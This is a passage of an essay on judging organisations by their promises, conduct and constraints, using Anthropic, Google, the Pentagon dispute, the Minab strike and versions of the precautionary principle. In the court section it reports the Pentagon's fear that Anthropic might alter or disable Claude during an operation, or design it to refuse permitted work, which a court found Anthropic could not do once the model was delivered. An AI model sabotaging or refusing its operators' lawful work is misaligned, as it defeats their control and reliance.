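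These files also contain weaker material, such as accounts of lobbying from unnamed sources, and the critics sometimes treat an impression as a promise. Several people, including an early investor, came away from conversations with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors' best. Anthropic has since released such models repeatedly. Some employees have said that holding back was only the company's general strategy at the time and never a commitment. If they are right, Anthropic changed a declared intention, and the fair complaint is that it did not tell the people who were relying on it. Listing the episode as a broken promise assumes that Anthropic made a commitment, which is the point in dispute.

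The larger difficulty is that a case file lists broken commitments without recording how many the company made. Ten broken out of twelve would be damning, but ten out of several hundred might be better than most companies manage. Someone looking for betrayals has no reason to record that Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards when its policy required them, even though this somewhat burdened innocent customers. Anthropic has its own web page listing its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, an idea Wang and colleagues recommend to other companies. The page has the opposite bias, since Anthropic chooses what to put on it. To work out what share of its promises Anthropic has kept, a reader would have to combine the page with the critics' files, and would still have no record of most of what its staff promised in private.

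## Whether to judge an organisation by its intent or its behaviour

Even a complete record of the promises a company has kept describes only its past. People who consult such a record usually want to know what the company will do next, when it may have more to gain from breaking its word. The usual advice to ignore what companies say and watch what they do is mostly good, but the argument for it relies on conditions that AI companies often don't meet.

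### The case for behaviour

A company can easily claim good intentions. One that cares about patients' privacy can write "we care about your privacy" on its website, and so can one that plans to sell their letters. Since both have a reason to write it, a patient who reads the sentence learns almost nothing about which kind of company it is.

Organisations often give up more by keeping a promise than by making one. When Calder deletes a note after thirty days, it loses data that it could have used to improve its product. A company that meant its promise will usually accept that loss, while one that made the promise to win customers will probably look for a way to avoid it. Outsiders can therefore rule out many insincere companies by checking which ones accept the loss. A ten-year guarantee on a washing machine is informative for the same reason. The maker of a bad machine could print the same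 guarantee, but honouring it would mean paying for repeated repairs.

The argument works only if the conduct requires a company to give up or risk something substantial, and outsiders can see it. Some conduct requires little, such as joining an industry forum, for which Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies a point. Some statements carry a serious risk, because a company that misleads investors in a share prospectus can end up paying them damages. It is therefore more useful to sort evidence by how much the company gives up or risks than by whether it consists of words or deeds, and the two only roughly match. Visibility is a harder problem. A company gives up something substantial when it deletes patients' notes, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so.

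### What a record of conduct leaves out

A new organisation has no record, and by the time it has one, its customers may depend on it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a general version of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The hospital could have gone back to its typists in its first month with Calder, when it had nothing to judge Calder by, but the typists had gone by the time it had four years of evidence.

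Collingridge proposed proceeding by trial and error, in steps small enough to undo. The hospital could have tried Calder in one clinic and kept a second supplier. That would have limited its dependence on Calder for letters but would not have protected the patients in the trial, because Calder would already have had their notes.

A good record may also come from a time when there was little to gain by breaking a promise. Calder's four good years show that its founders would forgo a modest benefit for their patients' sake, but not whether they would forgo a very large one, and they sold when a buyer offered it. Some commitments have no record at all. Until the conditions for a pause arose, nobody could show whether Anthropic would keep its commitment to pause.

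Finally, the same act can come from good will, fear or luck. Calder might delete notes because its founders respect patients, because they are afraid of the regulator, or because their storage supplier wipes its disks every month. An inspector would find the same empty disk in each case. But founders who act from fear may stop deleting notes when the regulator loses interest, and deletion that depends on the supplier will stop when they change to another one.

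### What stated intent adds

Observers need some account of what a company intended before they can judge its conduct. Keeping a note for forty days breaks Calder's promise only because Calder said it would keep notes for thirty. The law and ordinary ethics also set standards, so a company can't escape judgement by promising nothing, but those standards are rarely as exact as a number of days.

Intent also separates error from bad faith. Suppose two companies each keep patients' notes ten days too long, one because of a software fault and the other because a manager wanted the data. The patients' loss may be the same, but a better engineer could fix the first company's problem, whereas the second company should be replaced. Outsiders can't see intentions directly, so they have to look at more behaviour: whether the company reported the problem itself, profited from it, or repeated it. Anthropic's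 admission that it finished a round of tests three days late was better evidence of good faith than any general statement about its values.

Stated intent is most useful in situations that haven't arisen before. If Calder starts recording consultations, its history with typed notes doesn't establish what it will do with the recordings. But suppose a founder once explained that Calder deletes notes because patients speak to their doctors in confidence. That reason applies to recordings too, so the hospital has some basis for predicting that Calder will delete them. How reliable the prediction is depends on whether the founder was sincere and how likely she is to stay in charge. New situations are also where outsiders have the least past behaviour to check her explanation against.

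### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how to weigh a record of small kept promises against one large broken one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is committed, meaning it usually keeps its promises even when they are costly. The observer updates this estimate using Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the company is committed by the chance of seeing the new evidence if it is committed, divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't.

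Suppose a committed company keeps an easy promise 95 per cent of the time and an uncommitted one does so 85 per cent of the time. Each kept promise then multiplies the odds that the company is committed by 95/85, or about 1.12. Five kept promises raise odds of 1 to 1 to about 1.74 to 1, a probability of 64 per cent. If the company then drops a difficult promise, which a committed company would do 20 per cent of the time and an uncommitted one 80 per cent, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were. The probability is now about 30 per cent, well below the initial 50 per cent.

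| Evidence | Chance if committed | Chance if not | Probability of commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| Five cheap promises kept | 95% each | 85% each | 64% |
| Then a costly promise dropped | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Or the costly promise kept | 80% | 20% | 87% |
| Or the costly promise kept under threat of a lawsuit | 80% | 60% | 70% |

On these numbers, a company would have to keep about twelve easy promises to offset breaking one difficult one. Even this is too favourable to the company, because the calculation treats the five promises it kept as independent. If one diligent person in the communications department kept all five, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the final figure is about 22 per cent. The lawsuit row shows why motives matter, since compliance is weak evidence of commitment when even an uncommitted company would probably have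 complied.

The inputs to this calculation are matters of judgement. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone would have been a mistake, so he would expect even a well-meaning company to drop a commitment to do so. If a committed company would drop it 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, the probability that the company is committed falls only from 64 per cent to 57. People who agree about what Anthropic did can therefore draw very different conclusions about the company, because they disagree about what a good company would have done.

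### Google's weapons pledge

Military work is a good test of these arguments because it has made several developers choose between a public promise and a powerful customer. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Employees protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). Sundar Pichai, now chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also listed kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, including surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms" and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people (DatacenterDynamics).

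Google removed these pledges on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies should win. They said Google would respect widely accepted principles of international law and judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

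That is a respectable position, and many people who opposed military AI in 2018 have since changed their minds. Google was also entitled to change the pledge, since it was a policy. But the post didn't mention that Google had dropped it, so readers who hadn't seen the old list would not have known. Outsiders could check whether Google kept the old rule, but its replacement depends on a judgement that only Google can make.

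Google's later conduct was mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Two months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees protested. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the contract has language about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but gives Google no veto over what the government does and requires it to adjust its safety filters on request. An observer might not have predicted the withdrawal from the new principles alone, and probably would not have predicted the contract from the withdrawal alone.

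Other developers had already relaxed their rules on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. That November Meta exempted American agencies and their contractors from its own ban on military use. Three companies with very different leaders made similar changes within about thirteen months, so the character of any one leader is unlikely to be the main explanation. All three faced the same rivals and much the same potential customers.

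### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's case is different because it kept limits that its customer wanted removed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those terms were in force, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.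 He might instead use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow AI to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. On surveillance, he objected that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

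The Pentagon also had a serious argument that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than a private supplier, should decide how the military fights within the law. One official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception, and a commander could reasonably object to that. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

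So the two sides described nearly the same intentions but disagreed about whether the Pentagon's word was enough. Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract because a later defence secretary might intend something else. The hospital should likewise have wanted Calder's deletion rule in its contract. The spokesman's assurance also didn't cover the legal surveillance that worried Amodei.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When the formal letter arrived, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were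 unaffected. Both statements may be true, but a company has a reason to stress the larger loss when suing for relief and the smaller one when trying to keep its customers.

Even on the milder account, this is probably the clearest case of a frontier developer acting to its own disadvantage. Hegseth had made his threats before Anthropic refused, so the company knew roughly what it might lose by refusing. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity, and a business known for caution may well gain customers and recruits from a public fight. But a company that only wanted publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it.

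It is less clear how far this should raise anyone's opinion of Anthropic's other promises. The version of its scaling policy that dropped the commitment to pause took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline. In a single week, Anthropic gave up one costly commitment and kept another at considerable expense. A single probability that it "keeps costly promises" would hide this difference. O'Neill's advice to ask about reliability in the relevant matters works better here, because the week is good evidence about Anthropic's commitment to its two military limits but little evidence about whether it would pause.

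### Judging Anthropic's intent in court

The designation depended on a judgement about Anthropic's intent. Michael had warned in a memo that a hostile Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. In August the California court found that it couldn't. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government had largely given up that argument by then, and its remaining case rested on what the judge called "trust".

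The judge compared the government's stated fear of sabotage with its behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying a product he was about to call a security risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its next model, Mythos. The judge concluded that people who really expected sabotage would not have acted this way, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

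In September an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, upholding by two to one a parallel designation made under a different statute (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. At the hearing in May, he had said that AI would be totally different in three months (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice.

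Katsas is right that years of good behaviour by one model don't guarantee that its replacement will behave well. But that is true of every developer's models, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon also tests each version itself, which partly addresses the problem.

The amount of evidence someone needs should also depend on what they want to do with it. A customer needs very little evidence to stop relying on a supplier, and the California judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked. A penalty that also drives away other customers should require more evidence, because otherwise any organisation with enough power could punish a critic by saying it didn't trust them. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks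 the court probably will.

### Minab and the reach of control

The president's order gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. The war with Iran began the next day, 28 February, and an American airstrike hit a primary school in the town of Minab that same day. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

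American forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the system uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest targets, rank them and match weapons to them. EconoTimes, summarising what people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg, reports that military records still listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. The specialists who assess risks to civilians had not looked at the site. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

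In June Amodei said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that its principle, "a human makes the final decision", had been obeyed. The Next Web objects that he couldn't know the principle had been obeyed if he didn't know how the models had been used. That is slightly unfair, because he could have known that the military requires a person to approve every strike without knowing what Claude contributed to this one. But he was relying on the Pentagon's procedures and couldn't check whether anyone had followed them, so it would have been more accurate to say that he believed the principle had been obeyed.

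Anthropic's limit rules out a weapon with no human in the loop, but it also permits a tired officer to approve a long list of targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace makes hurried approval more likely, though it doesn't show how long anybody spent on the school, since many people worked in parallel and some targets were presumably on lists before the war. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute has warned, as The Next Web reports, that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

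On the public evidence, Anthropic meant its limit and accepted heavy losses to keep it, and nobody has shown that the military broke it at Minab. Someone judging the company by its intentions or its conduct would therefore find little to complain of, but would miss how little Anthropic controls. A company's promise about how other people will use its product is only as reliable as its ability to check, and Anthropic's limits on military use exist only in a contract. It can't enforce them technically or see whether anyone is following them. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is deployed, which helped to clear it of being a potential saboteur but also leaves it unable to police its own rules.

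### Incentives and constraints

Intentions are hard to see and evidence from conduct comes late, so outsiders can also look at what would constrain an organisation whatever its leaders wanted. Hardin's account of trust relies on one such constraint, the other party's interest in continuing the relationship. Contracts, laws, voting rights and employees who might resign can also act as constraints. Outsiders can often examine these before deciding whether to rely on a company, which eases Collingridge's problem. Some also survive a sale or a change of chief executive.

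The constraints on an organisation have to be strong enough, though, and they can weaken without any announcement. Google's employees stopped the Maven contract in 2018. In 2026 a similarly clear protest failed to stop the classified contract, and Fortune reports that management refused to back down. Relying on staff to hold Google to its principles would have worked for several years and then failed. Some constraints are weak from the start. The Decoder cites legal experts who think the safeguards in Google's contract have no legal force, because the company has no right to stop a use that it considers a violation.

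Incentives may also favour the wrong conduct. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI kept full control of its safety systems, which might protect the public better than a contractual limit that nobody can monitor. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the Pentagon did find another supplier the same day. One company's refusal may be admirable, but it may change little about what the military does unless its rivals also refuse or a law binds them all.

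Constraints and intentions also depend on each other. No contract covers every case, so a supplier that looks for gaps will find them, and a supplier with decent intentions will sometimes do the right thing even when the contract doesn't require it. But when the potential harm is irreversible, a tested constraint is a better reason to rely on a supplier than a sincere promise or a good record under easier conditions.

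A constraint also needs somebody independent to apply it. In the Minab case, the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, the operator of the targeting system and the investigator of the strike. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a rather crude remedy in its version of the annual defence bill. According to Amnesty International USA, it would limit Hegseth's travel budget, whatever his intentions, until he releases the investigation.

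## The precautionary principle and its versions

Governments usually restrict an activity because they have evidence that it does harm, but sometimes the evidence comes too late to be much use. Regulators did little about asbestos for a long time because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time there was proof, many people had already breathed it in. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act sooner in such cases, but they disagree about how much sooner and how little evidence should be enough.

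### From German law to the European Commission

The West German government adopted *Vorsorge*, or care taken in advance, as a basis for its first environmental programme in 1971. It was little more than a slogan at first, but German lawyers gradually separated it from *Gefahrenabwehr*, the older duty to avert danger. As Cousy explains in *The Precautionary Principle* (1996), danger exists legally only when damage is probable. If a factory's fumes will probably make its neighbours ill, the authorities avert a danger by making the owner fit filters. Precaution starts earlier, when people only suspect a problem. For example, they might suspect that the fumes are harmless on their own but damage a distant forest when they mix with other factories' fumes.

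According to *Precautionary principle*, a page by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), the state can act on plausible or serious signs of a risk without being convinced that the risk is real. The polluter may then have to refute those signs. The response can range from collecting more information to a ban.

The idea spread through agreements on pollution at sea. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". Three years later they promised to act against certain long-lasting poisons "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The second promise is much bolder, because evidence can be quite good without being absolutely clear.

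The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." measures to protect the environment. But the measures had to be "cost-effective", and states had to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". A government that accepts the principle can therefore still object that a measure costs too much, even though it can't justify delay by saying it is waiting for certainty.

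Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others proposed a stronger version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and the participants' statement appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", without requiring the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. They added that an activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The participants included people from Greenpeace and a steelworkers' union, but nobody from a chemical company.

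The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) puts more limits on the principle, partly because the Commission worried that governments would use it as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. It wanted a scientific evaluation first, and action only if this gave "reasonable grounds for concern". Any measures should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and be open to review as the science improves. They should not aim at zero risk. The right response might be a ban, a research programme, a public warning or no action. But the Commission gave protecting health more weight than economic considerations, and it told regulators to listen to a minority of scientists if they were credible.

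The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that formulations like these share a structure. Each specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence that the harm might happen, and a response required when both conditions hold.

| Text | Kind of harm | Level of evidence | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Short of full certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
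| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links still unproven | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects on health or the environment worse than the EU's chosen level of protection allows | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Choose a proportionate response and review it |

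Two people can support "the precautionary principle" but disagree about every column of this table, so it helps to ask which version someone means before arguing with them.

### One insecticide under three versions

Suppose a company has developed an insecticide for apple orchards. In a small trial, three of ten beehives near treated trees died over the winter, compared with one of ten elsewhere. If the insecticide were harmless, chance would still put at least three of the four dead hives in the treated group about 29 per cent of the time. Scientists would not normally count this as a finding, because they would rather miss a real effect for a while than report a false one. A regulator may reasonably prefer to risk a false alarm, since a threefold rise in deaths would be a disaster for beekeepers if it were real.

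Under a weak version of the principle, such as the one agreed at Rio, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The regulator can't approve the insecticide just because nobody has proved that it kills bees. She might ban spraying while the trees are in blossom, or license the product in one valley and count the hives. Alan Randall, an economist who has written a book on precaution, favours measures like the second, which limit the harm while also producing better evidence. But the regulator could also approve the insecticide without restrictions if she concluded that any restriction would cost growers more than it was worth, since the weak version only requires her to have a better reason than uncertainty.

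Other versions only shift the burden of proof. Companies can sell most products unless somebody shows that they are dangerous. Shifting the burden to the company matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever has the burden then loses. The trial with ten hives is inconclusive, so the insecticide stays on sale if the beekeepers have to prove that it is harmful. If the company has to prove that it is safe, it must keep the insecticide off the market until it has run and paid for a larger trial that provides better evidence.

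The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception, common among critics, that the company would have to prove safety with absolute certainty. A regulator still has to choose the standard of proof, and could choose a low one. She might approve an insecticide that carries some risk because a trial of two hundred hives showed only slightly higher losses. Shifting the burden also gives the company a reason to investigate harm, which it has reason to avoid doing if it may sell its product until someone proves harm.

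Under a strong version, the company may not sell the insecticide until it has shown that the insecticide is safe. The United Nations came close to this ten years before Rio, in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". How strict the rule is depends on what counts as showing safety. If 300 hives came through a trial unharmed, that would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate of harm above about 1 per cent. In a country with a million hives, 1 per cent is 10,000. A company that had to show near-certain safety might never manage it, however safe its insecticide was.

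European Union pesticide law resembles the strong version but is more moderate. As the European Commission describes it, a pesticide needs approval before anyone can sell it, and the authorities may not approve it until they can evaluate the risk to human health with "sufficient certainty". Medicines and food additives also need prior approval. For other products, the Commission preferred to decide case by case when a producer should have to supply the proof, rather than require prior approval for all of them.

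### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. He defines the strong version as requiring regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But if a regulator refuses a new insecticide because it might be harmful, growers will either lose part of their crop or keep using the old one, which may be harming orchard workers. Those are possible risks to health too, so the principle forbids the regulator both to approve the insecticide and to refuse it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because common biases in how they judge danger lead them to focus on some risks and overlook others.

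In March 2021 several European governments suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine, citing the precautionary principle, after reports of rare blood clots in 25 of about 20 million people who had received it. Governments that carried on vaccinating replied that the delay would kill more people than the clots. Both groups had a precautionary argument, and the principle alone was not enough to decide which risk to avoid.

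Sunstein thinks the weak version escapes this problem only by being trivial, since no sensible person demands certainty before acting. But some people running regulatory agencies and chemical companies seem to have demanded it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites European case studies in which people with some evidence of harm did nothing because the proof was incomplete. The weak version also has consequences for method. Cost-benefit analysis in its usual form needs probabilities, so an agency that relies on it alone will tend to put off decisions when it has no probabilities to use. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that even a weak principle requires the agency to find another method for those cases.

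The encyclopedia argues that Sunstein's criticism of the strong version attacks a straw man, because most formulations apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equally bad. This is a fair defence of the Rio wording, but less so of the Wingspread statement, which sets no minimum level of harm. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, so he and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Both need a way to narrow the principle without simply choosing the answer they like.

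### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's tests

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrows the precautionary principle using maximin, a rule discussed by the political philosopher John Rawls. Maximin tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too timid. Someone following it would take £60 for certain over a coin toss for £55 or £1,000. But Rawls thought maximin made sense under certain conditions, and Gardiner argued in 2006 that these are the conditions for precaution. The conditions are that nobody can confidently estimate the probabilities, that the people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic, not just imaginable.

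The orchard case meets these conditions if the older insecticides work nearly as well and the new one might permanently wipe out the region's bees. It doesn't meet them if a new pest is destroying the apple trees and only the new insecticide kills it, because growers then care a lot about what they would gain. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply in that second case, so it avoids Sunstein's contradiction. The condition about gains is the hardest to apply fairly because it doesn't specify whose view counts. A beekeeper may regard a slightly better apple harvest as trivial, but a grower with a mortgage won't.

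Greg Bognar objects that no special principle is needed for this. He argues that people who know nothing about the odds can treat all the outcomes as equally probable, choose the option with the best average result, and reach the same decisions in the cases Gardiner cares about. Critics reply that equal probabilities make ignorance look like knowledge. If the regulator lists two outcomes, that the bees survive or that they die out, each gets 50 per cent. If she splits survival into three kinds, the probability of extinction drops to 25 per cent, although she has learned nothing about bees.

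Martin Peterson made a more sweeping objection in 2006, when he claimed to have proved that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* disputes three of his premises, one of them on the ground that people can't always measure different kinds of loss on a common scale. Peterson also assumes that decision-makers can list every possible outcome and rank them all, which most people who appeal to precaution don't know enough to do.

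In a 2014 book, Steel proposes testing each version of the principle before using it. The first test is consistency, meaning that a version must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose the regulator's rule is to restrict any product if there is any evidence that it might seriously harm bees or people. Under this rule, the small trial is enough to restrict the new insecticide. But if an old survey contains weak evidence that the existing insecticide damages orchard workers' nerves, the rule also forbids her to send growers back to that one, so it fails the test. Steel would have her raise the standard of evidence just enough to remove the contradiction. If she counts only controlled trials, the bee result still qualifies but the survey doesn't, so she can restrict the new insecticide and send growers back to the existing one.

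The other test is efficiency, which requires the regulator to choose the least costly precaution that a consistent version of the principle recommends. If banning sprays during blossom protects the bees as well as a total ban would, she should ban them only during blossom. For Steel, a precaution is proportionate when it meets the tests of both consistency and efficiency.

This answers Sunstein's logical point, but it leaves the regulator a lot of discretion. If she sets the standard of evidence after reading the studies, she can choose one that admits the study she likes and excludes the other. The orchard workers would have reason to suspect that she had done so. If there were controlled trials on both sides, no standard of evidence would separate them, and she would have to compare the two harms directly, which is what Sunstein wanted her to do.

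### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, narrow the principle differently, reserving it for ruin, which they define as harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it unable to recover. For such harm their version is very strong, because they would prohibit an action suspected of risking ruin unless science had shown with near-certainty that it was safe.

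Their argument is partly arithmetic. A 1 per cent chance of irreversible disaster may look acceptable if the benefits are large, but a society that takes 50 independent risks of this size has about a 39 per cent chance of disaster at some point. The chance rises to 63 per cent after 100 such risks and 95 per cent after 300. In general, the chance of at least one disaster from *n* independent risks, each with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Smaller risks add up more slowly, but at one in 10,000, the figure that Taleb and colleagues use, the chance of disaster still reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 exposures. Somebody who approves each risk because it is small will keep approving them, and a long run without disaster doesn't show that the next risk is safe.

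They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, because they measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how severe it is, and ruin lasts for ever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This argument doesn't depend on the risk being repeated, so if it is sound, it rules out even a single exposure.

Taleb and colleagues apply the principle only to risks of ruin, which gives them a good answer to people who say that precaution would stop anyone crossing the road. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but her mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. Taleb and colleagues leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management for a similar reason, since an accident could be terrible but would be local, and scientists have studied the risks for decades. They worry more about genetically modified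 crops, and would severely limit them, because these crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and because a large part of the world's food comes from a few crops.

That last step has drawn a lot of criticism. The NESS (2014) called the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute", and biologically naive. Daily Maverick (2019) questioned whether fears of ruin from these crops were warranted. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter. But the expert can work out how long a gambler will last only if he already knows what is on the wheel, and whether planting modified maize could cause ruin is mostly a question for biologists.

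The arithmetic also depends on the risks being independent and staying the same size. If people learn from each attempt and halve the danger every time, starting from 1 per cent, the total never reaches 2 per cent. The uncertainty may also be about a single fact. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a technology is fatal the first time anyone uses it, and otherwise it is harmless. Using it 50 times is then no more dangerous than using it once. The total reaches 39 per cent only if a society keeps taking new risks without getting better at managing them. That is possible, particularly if the society keeps inventing new technologies, but it has to be shown in each case.

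The appeal to infinity is weaker. It brings back Sunstein's objection, because refusing a technology might also lead to ruin. There is a minute chance, for example, that better crops would prevent a famine that would otherwise start a world war. If every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, then both options are infinitely bad, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the famine argument as a red herring and blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy. They may well be right about hunger, but their calculation works only if refusing carries exactly zero chance of ruin. Elsewhere they treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. Once some tiny chances count as zero, the dispute is over which ones, and calling ruin infinitely bad doesn't help to decide that.

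A more modest argument survives these objections. Even if ruin is very bad but not infinitely bad, anyone who approves risky projects one at a time should keep track of their combined risk and consider what would happen if every similar project got the same decision.

### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a transhumanist, proposed a rival rule called the proactionary principle. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. More starts from the view that the freedom to innovate is valuable and perhaps critical to humanity, so he thinks anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to make the case for it. They should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, count the benefits lost as well as the harms avoided, and keep any restriction in proportion to the size and probability of the danger. More also wants people to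 judge the risks of new technology by the same standards as natural risks.

The European Commission would have accepted much of this, since it also asked for science, proportion and an account of the harm inaction could do. It and More differ on what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. After a trial with three dead hives against one, the insecticide would probably go on sale under More's rule, and the beekeepers would have to show that it does more harm than good.

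More's default has serious arguments in its favour. Regulators are tempted to be too strict because people can see the victims of a dangerous product, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had been approved sooner. Inventors also learn a great deal by trying things and fixing what goes wrong, as they did with bridges and aircraft. But this works only if the damage shows up quickly and can be repaired. Asbestos met neither condition, and the loss of a region's bees might not either. More's default also requires proof from the people least able to provide it. The beekeepers would need either the company's data or the money for their own trial, and a company that can keep selling while the doubt lasts has little reason to help them.

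## Whether the precautionary principle fits AI

The insecticide in the orchard example had one suspected harm, but AI models have many, and a model that might help someone build a weapon might also help someone else find a drug. So it helps to set out the argument for precaution in steps.

1. Powerful AI could cause serious or irreversible harm.
2. Scientists cannot yet settle how likely this is.
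3. Effective measures are available at a proportionate cost.
4. So governments and developers should not wait for certainty before taking those measures.

The argument follows the Rio wording, so it relies on a fairly weak version of the precautionary principle and does not require anyone to prove that AI is safe.

### Serious or irreversible harm

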